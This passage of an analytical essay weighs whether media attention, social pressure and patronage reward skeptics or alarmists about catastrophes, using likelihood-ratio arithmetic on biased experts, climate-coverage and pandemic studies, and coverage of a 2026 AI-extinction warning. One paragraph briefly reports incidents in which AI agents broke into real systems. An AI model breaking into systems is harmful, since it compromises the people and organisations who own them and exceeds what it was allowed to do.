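People who hold this view also say that skeptics are punished. Someone who calls a feared disaster unlikely can seem not to care about its victims, and colleagues who see that person shamed may keep their own doubts to themselves. In an interview with Pinker published by Singju Post, the journalist Michael Moynihan described efforts during the COVID-19 pandemic to remove dissenters from YouTube and Twitter, cut off their advertising income and shame them. Pinker agreed that people probably trust science less as a result. If people who hold this view are right, some skeptics stay silent, and an outsider who judges by public statements will overestimate how much experts agree.

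Suppose that 40 of 100 experts are skeptics. If half of them keep quiet and all the others speak, the public hears 20 skeptics and 60 alarmed experts, so skeptics seem to be a quarter of the field. If half of the alarmed experts also keep quiet, skeptics make up 40% of the experts the public hears, which is their true share. The argument therefore has to show both that skeptics are punished and that alarmed experts are punished less.

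People who raise the alarm also have plenty of complaints. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people who fear AI are paranoid and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker denied attacking Alexander personally and repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Marcus rejects Coxon's prediction but defended him against people who were lying about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

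In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, a large minority of researchers must have put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 10%. Most of them have probably never said so in public, but most researchers never discuss extinction publicly at all, and someone who answers 5% is hardly a skeptic. Quiet skeptics certainly exist, but the survey can't show whether they stay quiet out of fear.

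### From bad news to unlikely disasters

Pinker's argument about news works best for events that have happened, such as wars and plane crashes. Human extinction has not happened, so the news covers people predicting it. The examples that come to mind are mostly fictional, and Pinker counts more than 250 end-of-the-world films. He also says that people who can picture two scenarios equally well may think them equally likely. If so, a very improbable catastrophe can still hold an audience when it is easy to imagine, though one that nobody has filmed would presumably hold less attention.

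Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) takes the long record of failed predictions as a sign that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. This record is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody could write such an essay after a prediction of that kind had come true. A steady demand for doom also doesn't easily explain why panic broke out in September 2026. Ball points out that Coxon's warning wasn't new, since Nick Bostrom had made the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking had repeated it for years. Neither set off a comparable panic. Ball suggests that unease about the speed of AI's progress had been building, which would mean that audiences were responding to actual developments in AI as well as to the apocalyptic story.

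Ball also observes that promises of utopia get more clicks than accounts of AI as a useful tool that produces a lot of junk. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attracted attention by forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. The media may reward extreme claims of any kind. If so, a skeptic who calls the whole idea science fiction could do well, and people with moderate and complicated views would lose out.

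Even a real preference for gloom need not benefit the gloomy expert. A newspaper gets its readers whichever alarmed expert it quotes, while each expert's share of the attention also depends on how scarce that expert's view is. Let a be the share of quotations that go to alarmed experts, and s the share of experts who are skeptics. An alarmed expert then gets

[a / (1 − a)] × [s / (1 − s)]

times as much attention as a skeptic. Suppose that reporters give alarm 80% of the space. If half of the experts are skeptics, an alarmed expert gets four times as much attention as a skeptic. If a fifth are skeptics, the two get the same. If only a tenth are, each skeptic gets 2.25 times as much as an alarmed colleague, even though alarm still fills most of the page.

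Pinker may have benefited from his optimism, since an optimist has less competition when most other authors are predicting disaster. Marchese (2021) wrote in *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong* that being a voice of positivity in a dark time had been "a boon" for him.

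## The view that the incentives cancel or settle nothing

People who reject both accusations may say that motives have nothing to do with truth, so it doesn't matter who gains from predicting or dismissing a catastrophe. Or they may say that the rewards for skepticism and alarm are about equal, so readers can ignore both. People often make these claims together, but whether the rewards are equal matters only if motives are relevant, which the first claim denies.

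### Why a motive is not a refutation

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. When the reason given is the speaker's self-interest, the fallacy is usually called a circumstantial *ad hominem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that pollution from their factories is within the law. The industrialists benefit from this result, but the studies may still be sound.

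C. S. Lewis called a version of this mistake "Bulverism" in a 1941 essay. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his mother dismiss his father's geometry on the grounds that he was a man. Lewis says a Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" (quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). He imagines someone who has done his accounts and believes he has a lot of money in the bank. Nobody can tell whether this is wishful thinking by studying the man's psychology. Someone has to check the sum, and his wishes help to explain the error only if the sum is wrong.

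Ng's letter in The Batch is open to this objection, because its subtitle already calls the dangers "unrealistic". A reader who thinks they are realistic will want that question settled first. Yampolskiy sorts skeptics by their reasons for doubt, which is open to the same objection, though he also replies to some of their arguments.

A bad motive doesn't make a belief likely to be false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that wishful thinking is unreliable, but so is a magic eight-ball, which still gets half of its yes-or-no answers right. For a motive to count against a belief, it would have to lead people to false beliefs more often than to true ones, which is rare. The same goes for admirable motives, since a politician can be brave in taking a stand that costs her campaign donations and still be wrong.

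Klement allows appeals to motive against one kind of argument, that a belief is probably true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. For example, somebody might argue that hundreds of AI researchers wouldn't fear extinction without good reason. A skeptic can fairly reply that social pressure or funding would explain the fear just as well. This reply weakens the argument but doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. People who feared extinction could have given the same reply when most machine-learning researchers were unworried.

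Hitchcock goes further in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, arguing that people who allege bias are usually giving a legitimate warning, not claiming a disproof. His example is a slide from a 2005 talk, which said that almost all criticism of climate predictions had backing from people with much to lose from a change in policy. The speaker agreed enthusiastically when Hitchcock suggested that the point was to make the audience scrutinize the critics carefully. But when Hitchcock had first asked what the audience should conclude, the speaker had said that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth, which is a much stronger claim than a warning.

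### A story for every statement

Another objection is that stories about motives are too easy to vary. In these stories, a safety researcher warns of disaster because the researcher's job depends on the danger, and an AI executive is reassuring because the company's profits depend on the product seeming safe. If the executive warns of disaster instead, Kayser-Bril can say that the industry is distracting regulators. Most of the story would also fit climate change or nuclear war. A motive that would explain an executive's warning and reassurance equally well doesn't help us decide which to believe.

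This is a good objection to motive stories that people make up after hearing the statement, but it is much weaker when there are data on what people with and without the motive say. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. If the two groups were testing equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were right, at least 33 of every 100 company studies gave a bad drug a good report. But the companies may have chosen to fund studies of drugs they already expected to do well.

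### What pressure does to an opinion

The usual measure of how much a known motive should reduce a reader's trust is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, explains it with boxes of balls. One box holds only white balls, and another holds one white ball and twelve black ones. A draw from the first box is 13 times as likely to be white, so drawing a white ball multiplies the odds on that box by 13.

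The same method applies to an expert's opinion. Suppose that an honest expert says "the risk is low" with probability 0.8 if the risk is low and 0.2 if it is high. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A reader who started at even odds and hears the expert say this should now be 80% confident that the risk is low.

Now suppose that half of the experts would say "low" whatever they believed, because of a sponsor or a nervous employer. The ratio becomes

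(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5,

and the reader's confidence should rise only from 50% to 60%. The opinion is still worth something, because the other half of the experts mean what they say.

If the incentives are mirror images, 30% of experts might always say "low" and another 30% always say "high", leaving 40% who are honest. The ratio for "low" is then

(0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) / (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.62 / 0.38,

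or about 1.6. The two pressures are exactly equal, and yet most of the information in the statement has gone.

| Experts | Chance of "low" if the risk is low | Chance of "low" if the risk is high | Strength of "low" as evidence of low risk | Strength of "high" as evidence of high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Half always say "low" | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 30% always say "low", 30% always say "high" | 62% | 38% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

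Equal pressure in both directions helps readers who simply count heads. Among a large number of independent experts, about 62% will say "low" if the risk is low and 38% if it is high, so the majority will probably still be right. When half of the experts always say "low", the majority says "low" either way, at 90% if the risk is low and 60% if it is high. A reader who knows about the pressure can use that difference to correct for it, but a reader who doesn't will be misled. Equal incentives can therefore remove the bias from a head count, but each opinion remains weaker evidence than an honest one. Three independent experts, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, have to agree to match one expert who is certainly honest.

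*Why smart people make weak arguments* comes close to claiming that the incentives are equal and opposite. It says that people who stand to gain from AI have come to believe their own hype, while intellectuals and artists whose livelihoods AI threatens accept weak arguments against it. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to think that the two pressures are equally strong. The two camps also don't correspond to skeptics and alarmists about catastrophe, since an artist who hates AI may think it far too stupid to cause one, and an enthusiast may fear that it will.

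Readers can do better than averaging the two sides if they can tell which 40% of the experts are under no pressure. They can then listen only to those experts and get back the full ratio of 4.

### Statements against interest

The ratio in the last column of the table is still 4 when half of the experts always say "low", because only an honest expert ever says "high". That happens with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the risk is high and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it is low. This is why testimony against interest is valuable, and why people have made so much of Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's changes of view about AI.

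But the ratio is only 4, because honest experts in this example are wrong a fifth of the time. Speaking against one's interest is evidence of honesty, not of special insight. A reader who started at even odds should be 80% confident that the risk is high, just as if all experts had been honest from the start.

Even a few people with the opposite motive reduce the value of testimony against the speaker's interest. If half of the experts always say "low" and a tenth always say "high", perhaps because a dramatic resignation would make them famous, the likelihood ratio for "high" falls to (0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) / (0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.42 / 0.18, or about 2.3. With equally strong incentives in both directions, it falls to 1.6, because neither statement clearly goes against the speaker's interest. People who say the incentives cancel should therefore give less weight to defectors from either side.

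### What the calculation assumes

The experts in these examples form their opinions independently. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and shows that their agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion. The same is true of somebody who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time but is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. If two of three experts with a ratio of 1.6 each are echoing the third, their combined ratio is still 1.6. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. One reason for doubt is that a follower may have been good at choosing whom to follow. Still, a thousand signatures on an open letter, for or against alarm, are not a thousand independent judgments.

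Readers also have to know the strength of the pressure and its direction. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what people should do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody knows which of them are, and suggests that this is the usual situation. Suppose a reader knows that half of the experts always give the same answer but has no idea whether it is "low" or "high". Averaging the two possibilities gives a ratio of 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9, for either statement, so the reader can't tell which one is testimony against interest.

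Guessing at the incentives behind a claim is risky, because people tend to guess in their own favor. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) studied how people's trust in a source depends on how expected its claim is. Someone who already thinks extinction is likely may find a skeptic's claim incredible and decide that the skeptic must have a financial motive. A convinced skeptic can reason the same way about a safety researcher, and the two will end up disagreeing more than they did at the start.

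The pressure must also be equally common whether the risk is low or high. If companies put more pressure on experts when the risk is high, a reassuring statement could be evidence of high risk. Suppose 30% of experts always say "low" when the risk is low, but 90% do when it is high. A reader would then hear "low" with probability 0.86 if the risk is low and 0.92 if it is high, so the statement would count slightly in favor of a high risk. This is a rare case in which a motive counts against a claim, but someone would have to show that companies behave this way.

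The calculation fails most badly when outlets choose who speaks. A television program that always books one skeptic will broadcast a skeptic whether the risk is low or high, so the ratio is 1 even if every guest is honest. Testimony against interest has the same weakness. In the earlier case, where half of the experts always say "low", a reporter might look for one insider willing to say "high". With ten insiders, the reporter will find at least one about 65% of the time if the risk is low and 99% of the time if it is high, so the ratio drops from 4 to about 1.5. With fifty insiders, the reporter will almost certainly succeed in either case, and the interview provides almost no evidence unless the audience learns how many people said no.

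Experts also choose their own subjects. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* notes that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean toward theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to a large survey of philosophers. Perhaps studying the arguments convinced them, but believers are also more likely to take up the subject. Similarly, people who have spent years on AI risk are the best informed about it and the most likely to have been worried before they began.

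### Arguments and unexplained opinions

All of this applies to opinions that a reader has to take on trust, not to arguments that the reader can check. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* isn't filled with the evidence its title calls for. The three run Mechanize, a company that is trying to automate work, so they have an obvious interest in the dispute, but anyone can check the book for that evidence.

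Most expert arguments mix statements that a layperson can judge with statements that they can't, which Goldman calls "esoteric". If an AI company's employee says that internal tests found a model harmless, an outsider can ask whether tests of that kind could have found the danger, but has to take the results on trust. The employee's stock options are a good reason to give the reported results less weight, but not to think the reasoning from them is bad. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), by Hahn, Harris and Corner, defends a Bayesian approach in which an argument's strength depends on both its content and its source. The less an expert explains, the more the source matters. A motive cannot refute an argument, but when an executive or a campaigner gives only a number for the chance of extinction, their motive can reasonably change how much weight people give that number.

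## Whether news coverage favors skeptics

Reporters covering a dispute often quote somebody from each side, a habit that scholars of journalism call the balance norm. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, trace it to the period when newspapers moved away from open partisanship and began to promise accuracy and objectivity. The norm is also convenient, because a reporter on deadline may have no way to check a claim about the climate and can quote an opponent instead. When experts largely agree, quoting both sides creates false balance.

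The study that made false balance famous was published in 2004. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined how five leading American newspapers had covered global warming up to 2002, and concluded that the coverage was out of step with the scientific consensus because reporters relied too heavily on balance. Maxwell Boykoff's follow-up found that American papers still diverged from the consensus in 2003 and 2004 but less so in 2005 and 2006, while British papers showed no significant divergence in any of those years. The best-known evidence of false balance therefore began to go out of date soon after it was published. Other scholars have still cited the 2004 article more than 800 times since 2016, often as proof of a continuing problem.

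Researchers have since counted how often skeptics appear in the news and how often newspapers pick up their press releases, and have examined what articles say about the science. Skeptics can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### How often skeptics appear

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, compared 386 climate contrarians with 386 climate scientists. They searched about 102,000 articles and blog posts on climate change, nearly all in English, from January 2000 to October 2016. They looked separately at 30 mainstream outlets, including the *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, the BBC and Fox News. Only 224 of the contrarians had any papers in the database of climate research, so for some comparisons they compared those 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists.

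| People compared | Outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 and 386 | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians by 49% |
| 386 and 386 | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians by 1% |
| 224 and 224 | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians by 5% |
| 224 and 224 | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists by 38% |

People usually cite the 49% lead, but most of it came from contrarians who weren't scientists and from blogs and smaller news sites. In mainstream outlets, the two full groups received about equal coverage. Petersen and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the balance norm, and compare it with the way early contrarians used the Fairness Doctrine, an American broadcasting rule that ended in 1987, to get equal time.

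The researchers chose the scientists for their citations but took the contrarians from three public sources. They drew 226 names from speakers at conferences held by the Heartland Institute, a think tank that opposes the consensus on climate, and from the lead authors listed on a contrarian report connected with it. The other 160 came from DeSmog, a website that profiles people it considers sources of climate disinformation. DeSmog has little reason to profile little-known contrarians, so the contrarian list probably leans toward people who were already getting attention.

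Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) concede much of this in *Addendum*. They say that, given how they selected the groups, it "would be tautological" to show merely that the contrarians had more media coverage and the scientists had more authority in science. They also say that they did not aim to measure how being a contrarian affects visibility, which is what anyone asking whether skepticism is rewarded would want to know. A scientist who turned contrarian might get more calls from reporters, but this study doesn't measure how many more.

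**Citations as a yardstick.** What the study does offer is a comparison of coverage with scientific standing. Papers by the 224 published contrarians had 130,833 citations, and papers by the 224 scientists had 992,206. In the mainstream outlets this works out to

1,619 / 130,833 ≈ 12.4 articles per thousand citations for contrarians, and

2,235 / 992,206 ≈ 2.3 articles per thousand citations for scientists.

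By this measure, the contrarians got about 5.5 times as much coverage as the scientists. The true ratio may be higher, because matching authors by surname and initials probably credited some contrarians with other people's papers. But the result depends heavily on whether coverage is divided by citations, papers or people. Per paper, the contrarians got about 2.7 times as much mainstream coverage, having published 3,367 papers to the scientists' 12,665. Per person, they got less than the scientists. The researchers had picked the scientists for having the most citations, so dividing by citations was bound to make their coverage look small.

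Petersen and colleagues partly answer this objection by looking at the 162 less-cited scientists on their list. Across all outlets, they averaged 1.7 articles per paper, compared with 1.0 for the 224 most-cited scientists and 15.4 for the contrarians. The gap is too wide to be explained by the choice of top scientists. But even these 162 were among the most-cited climate researchers in the world, and many of the contrarians had published very little.

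Citations give a reasonable rough idea of who knows whether humans are warming the planet, but they are a poor guide to who should appear in a story about a carbon tax. A senator who can block the tax belongs in that story even with no citations, and a good economist may have few in a database of climate research. Editors also want people who speak plainly and are easy to reach.

The 224 published contrarians appeared in 1,619 mainstream articles over almost 17 years, about seven each. The attention was also very uneven. Across all outlets and all 386 contrarians, the average was 104 articles but the median was 22.5, and the most visible had more than a thousand. For the scientists, the average was 57.5 and the median was five. A few people on each side appeared regularly, while a typical contrarian appeared in the news or on a blog once or twice a year. That much attention would not make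 up for losing a career in climate science, though it might appeal to someone who never had such a career.

These counts include every mention, whether the article praised the person or ridiculed them. The researchers read 2,256 articles from six large outlets and found that most mentioned a person without quoting them. Reporters often quoted the scientists about science but rarely quoted the contrarians about it. The contrarians were more likely to appear in quotations about something else. Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* treated the groups more equally. About 7% of articles named people from both lists, compared with 12% in the *Wall Street Journal*. Articles that set one camp against the other may be more common, since a reporter could have quoted somebody on neither list.

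### Whose press releases get through

Press releases are useful for studying what newspapers choose to cover because researchers can collect the releases that newspapers ignored as well as the ones they used. For *Whose Messages Make the News on Climate?* (2020), the sociologist Rachel Wetts took roughly a fifth of the climate releases on a commercial news wire from 1985 to 2013. She used plagiarism-detection software to compare these 1,768 releases with 34,948 articles in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. The newspapers cited about 14% of the releases that opposed climate action and about 7% of those that supported it.

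Opponents sent out only about a tenth of the releases, however. If there were 100 opposing releases and 900 supporting ones, newspapers would cite 14 of the opposing releases (14%) and 63 of the supporting ones (7%). Opponents would have written 10% of all the releases but 18% of those cited, so they are clearly overrepresented. Supporters would still have four and a half times as many releases in the news. A campaigner for climate action can fairly complain that newspapers cite opposing releases at twice the rate of supporting ones, and an opponent can fairly complain that most of the cited releases support action.

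In this example, opponents wrote a tenth of the releases. To give each side equal space, newspapers would have had to cite an opponent's release nine times as often as a supporter's, but they actually did so only twice as often. This looks more like a moderate preference for the minority than a rule of quoting both sides equally, though Wetts takes it as support for the view that journalists practice false balance.

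Opposing releases were a tenth of the 1,768, or about 177, and 14% of those is about 25. With so few, the 14% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Opponents probably had an advantage, but it could have been much smaller or larger than two to one.

Coverage also varied by who sent the press release. Brown University's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020) reports that newspapers covered about 16% of releases from business coalitions and trade associations, compared with 9% from other kinds of organization. Releases from organizations specializing in science and technology had the lowest rate, at 2.9%. The raw percentages don't show how much of the opponents' advantage came from their message rather than from who they were. More than 80% of business releases supported climate action, as Wetts told DeSmog in *Mainstream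 News Prioritises Big Business and Opponents of Climate Action* (2020), so opposition alone doesn't explain the business groups' higher coverage.

Companies in extractive and highly polluting industries had no advantage in coverage. Wetts suggested in the Courthouse News article *Opponents of Climate Action Get More News Coverage Than Supporters, Study Finds* that reporters no longer saw these companies as disinterested. If so, a coal company has good reason to let a trade association or an outside expert speak for it, and a skeptic with no visible tie to the industry may be more useful to a sponsor than its own press office.

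The study defined "action" broadly, to include both policies against climate change and acknowledging that humans are causing it. It therefore put an organization that called warming a hoax in the same group as one that accepted the science but opposed a particular bill. The two-to-one advantage applies to the whole group, so the overall figures can't show whether organizations that doubted the science got any of it.

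### What the articles say about the science

McAllister and colleagues tested directly whether newspapers still present the cause of warming as an open question. They drew a random sample of 4,856 articles that 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had published from 2005 to 2019. Two people read each article independently. They set aside 2,194 articles that took no view on the causes of climate change and sorted the other 2,662:

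- 2,397 articles, or 90%, presented human activity as a significant cause, in line with the consensus.
- 150 articles, or 6%, gave roughly equal weight to the consensus and to its opponents.
- 113 articles, or 4%, denied the human contribution or treated it as negligible.
- Two articles blamed humans alone.

The share of coverage in line with the consensus rose from about 87% to 92% over the period. It was lowest in 2010, at 82%, soon after somebody hacked and released the emails of climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and highest in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement, at 96%.

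Three conservative papers stood out for matching the consensus less often. Only 71% of relevant articles in Canada's *National Post* and in Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and its Sunday edition did so, and 73% in Britain's *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday*, compared with 91% in the *New York Times* and 97% in the *Toronto Star*. The Australian figure is imprecise because it comes from just 52 articles. Still, columnists who doubted human-caused warming could clearly get published. One in five of the *National Post* articles played down the human role, and in the three conservative papers outright dismissal lowered the score as much as false balance did.

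Deciding which articles were balanced took some judgment. The category was meant for articles that gave human and natural causes of warming equal weight. It included a 2014 article in *The Times* of London about Richard Lindzen, a retired MIT meteorologist, who had told a parliamentary committee that doing nothing about climate change for 50 years would be better than present policies. The committee's chairman disagreed with him. Much of that exchange is about how dangerous warming is and what to do about it, rather than its causes. The pairs of readers agreed about 90% of the time, which is good but does not show whether they applied the category correctly.

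This study seems to conflict with Wetts, who found no sign that opponents' advantage had declined since the mid-2000s. Both results can be right, because an article can say that humans are warming the planet and then quote a trade association at length on why a climate bill would destroy jobs. McAllister and colleagues would count that article as accurate, and Wetts would count the trade association's release as covered. The two studies also used different sets of newspapers, and only Wetts included the *Wall Street Journal*. In CIRES's *Majority of climate change news coverage now accurate* (2021), Boykoff, who worked on both the 2004 study and the newer one, describes the same turn toward attacking policies that Coan and colleagues found in think tanks. Skeptics about the science seem to have lost much of their access to mainstream newspapers, while critics of climate policy may have kept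 theirs.

McAllister and colleagues describe earlier research that found journalists moving from balanced coverage toward interpretation, in which they quote a contrarian and explain why the contrarian is wrong. This is a clear improvement for readers. A hostile article can still help a skeptic sell a book, but it won't help much if the skeptic is trying to get a university job.

None of these three datasets includes data from after 2019. All three cover a field in which experts largely agree, and the balance norm helps skeptics most in such fields.

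### The pandemic and social media

In October 2020, soon after the Great Barrington Declaration against lockdowns, another group of scientists published a rival statement, the John Snow Memorandum, in *The Lancet*. It called for controlling the spread of the virus until vaccines and treatments arrived. According to Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?*, some academics used open letters to "cut through the noise" when research papers were going unnoticed among so many others.

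In *Citation impact and social media visibility* (2022), the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis tested critics' claim that the declaration was a fringe view by comparing its 47 original signatories with the memorandum's 34. He counted scientists as top-cited if they ranked roughly in the top 2% of their field, either over a whole career or in 2019 alone. Of the declaration's signatories, 21 (45%) were top-cited, compared with 15 (44%) of the memorandum's.

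The memorandum's signatories were more prominent on Twitter than the declaration's side. All 34 memorandum signatories had a personal account in April 2021, compared with 19 of the 47 people on the declaration's side. Ten memorandum signatories had more than 50,000 followers, compared with three for the declaration. By November the figures were 13 and four. Ioannidis argues that this "Twitter firepower" may have made the memorandum look like the dominant view and won its supporters more news coverage.

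If Ioannidis is right, skeptics of official pandemic policy were less visible than their credentials would predict. But the study counted Twitter followers, not news articles, and it offers no evidence that follower counts reflect news coverage. The median declaration signatory had no followers because most of the group had no account, so the figure doesn't show that Twitter's users rejected them. People also gained followers by commenting on the pandemic, so a large following in 2021 could be a result of taking a side as well as a reason the side did well. Two of the best-followed signatories, Martin Kulldorff and Jay Bhattacharya, had helped to write the declaration, so opposing lockdowns did not prevent people from finding a large audience.

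The paper's most disputed feature is the Kardashian index, or K-index, which compares a scientist's fame on Twitter with their citations:

*K* = followers / (43.3 × *C*<sup>0.32</sup>),

where *C* is the number of times other papers have cited the scientist. The bottom half of the fraction is the number of followers a scientist with that many citations would be expected to have. For someone with 10,000 citations it is about 825, so 50,000 followers give a *K* of about 61. For someone with 100 citations it is about 189, and the same following gives a *K* of about 265. The index's inventor called anyone who scored above 5 a "Science Kardashian". The 13 signatories with the largest followings in April 2021 scored between 363 and 2,569.

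*John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian* (2022), a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence, collects objections to the paper. Readers who wrote to the journal complained that Ioannidis had treated citations as a measure of scientific quality, had not disclosed conflicts of interest, and had named individual scientists without approval from an ethics board. They also pointed out that Twitter was one of the smaller social networks. Another Respectful Insolence post calls the K-index a "satirical bibliometrics index", which makes it an odd tool for ranking named colleagues. Ioannidis concedes in the paper that the cutoff of 5 is out of date because Twitter has grown so much, and that citations don't capture every kind of scholarship. The paper's main finding doesn't depend on the index, because follower counts alone show the same difference between the groups.

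The conclusion that the declaration was "clearly not a fringe minority report" is less well supported. The organizers of each statement chose whom to ask, so a list of 47 people that includes 21 distinguished ones shows that some distinguished scientists agreed with the declaration, but not whether 5% or 50% of the world's distinguished scientists did. Ioannidis himself had argued, two days before the declaration was signed, that the number of signatories shouldn't decide scientific truth (Ioannidis (2020), in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*). Counting the signatories' citations doesn't solve that problem.

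### Coverage of AI extinction

Jacob Coxon published his resignation from Anthropic and his warning about AI in a series of posts on September 8, 2026. By September 10 one of the posts had 24.1 million views, and the story had "dominated headlines and cable news", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Anderson Cooper interviewed him on television. The celebrity news site TMZ covered the interview in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) and told readers they didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. In another interview, reported in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon said AI development didn't look very different from *Terminator*.

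No skeptic about AI extinction seems to have drawn comparable attention in a week. A Bloomberg story in The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described Coxon's message as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry, so alarm alone doesn't explain the attention. He stood out because he had just given up his job and Evan Hubinger backed him from inside Anthropic. A resignation is also an event that newspapers can report the day it happens, while an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated and stays in the job creates no such event.

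Skeptics replied quickly. On September 10, Marcus called Coxon the "media darling of the moment" and complained that the media rarely separated what Coxon was in a position to know from what he was only guessing. The political site Talking Points Memo then recommended Marcus's piece to its readers in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. The same day, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, faulted Coxon for not saying what anyone should do about the danger, but didn't deny the risk.

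For a second view in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall interviewed computer-security specialists about incidents in which AI agents had broken into real systems, rather than finding someone to call extinction absurd. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits wouldn't predict the future, and said that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. The article has two sides, but the second is not a skeptic about catastrophe, and a researcher counting "alarmed" and "skeptical" quotations would have trouble classifying Dinaburg. An article like this may inform readers better than a heated argument between opponents, but it gives professional skeptics no work.

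Prominent skeptics still got plenty of coverage over the following month. In the October 1 interview in which he dismissed extinction, Yann LeCun also told Forlini that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was deluded. The next day another outlet ran a separate story about the interview, with the insult in the headline (Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). On October 8, *Quillette* published a long interview with the AI veteran Jerry Kaplan (Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). LeCun and Kaplan didn't need to resign to get this attention, because both were already well known and the alarm had created a demand for people who could answer it. Coverage of skeptics can therefore rise along with coverage of the alarm side. It is hard to say how much of LeCun's coverage was a reward for skepticism rather than for fame or for being rude about a rival.

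Commentators are also hard to classify because the same person can be skeptical in one appearance and alarming in another. On October 5, less than a month after telling Anderson Cooper not to worry about extinction, Marcus warned on Fox Business that AI would cost human lives and that the industry could not regulate itself (Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). The two positions are consistent, since an accident that kills a thousand people is very far from extinction, but a count that gave him a single label would misclassify one of the appearances.

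Commentators disagree about which way the coverage leans. Marcus thinks that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, complains that a "depressingly large share" of AI coverage in prestigious outlets dismisses the technology. Both could be right, since a newspaper can run one article saying that chatbots are useless and another saying that AI may kill everyone, but neither counts the articles. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complains more modestly that coverage of the debate doesn't give readers enough answers.

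No systematic count of who gets quoted on AI extinction has turned up so far. The examples above can't replace one, because a search for articles about Coxon will find plenty of them whether or not they are typical of the coverage. A useful count would start with a list of AI researchers chosen before looking at the news, such as everyone who presented at the main conferences in a given year. It would record what each had said in public about extinction, then count their appearances in a fixed set of outlets, in quiet months as well as in September 2026. It would also have to include the researchers whom reporters never contacted. They are probably the great majority on both sides, and without them nobody can tell whether researchers who speak up as skeptics are more likely to be heard than those who speak up in alarm.

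## Money from books, newsletters, think tanks and industry

Newspapers don't pay the people they quote. To make money from a public position, a person needs readers who buy books and subscriptions, or patrons, meaning the foundations, companies and rich individuals who provide grants, salaries or investment. Patrons often pay for what they want other people to read, so a think tank may willingly publish a book that loses money. A large number of skeptical books is therefore weak evidence that the public wants them.

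### Climate books and the think tanks behind them

In *The organisation of denial*, Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008) examined 141 English-language books from 1972 to 2005 that denied the seriousness of environmental problems. They found links between conservative think tanks and more than 92% of the books.

Big Think's *90% of Enviro Skeptic Books Have Think Tank Roots* links 130 of 141 environmentally skeptical books to think tanks. Of these, 62 had only an affiliated author, five had only a think tank as publisher, and 63 had both. Think tanks therefore published 68 of the 141 books, just under half, and presumably bore some of the cost. The other 62 links are harder to interpret, because an affiliation can mean a full-time salaried job or an unpaid title on a website.

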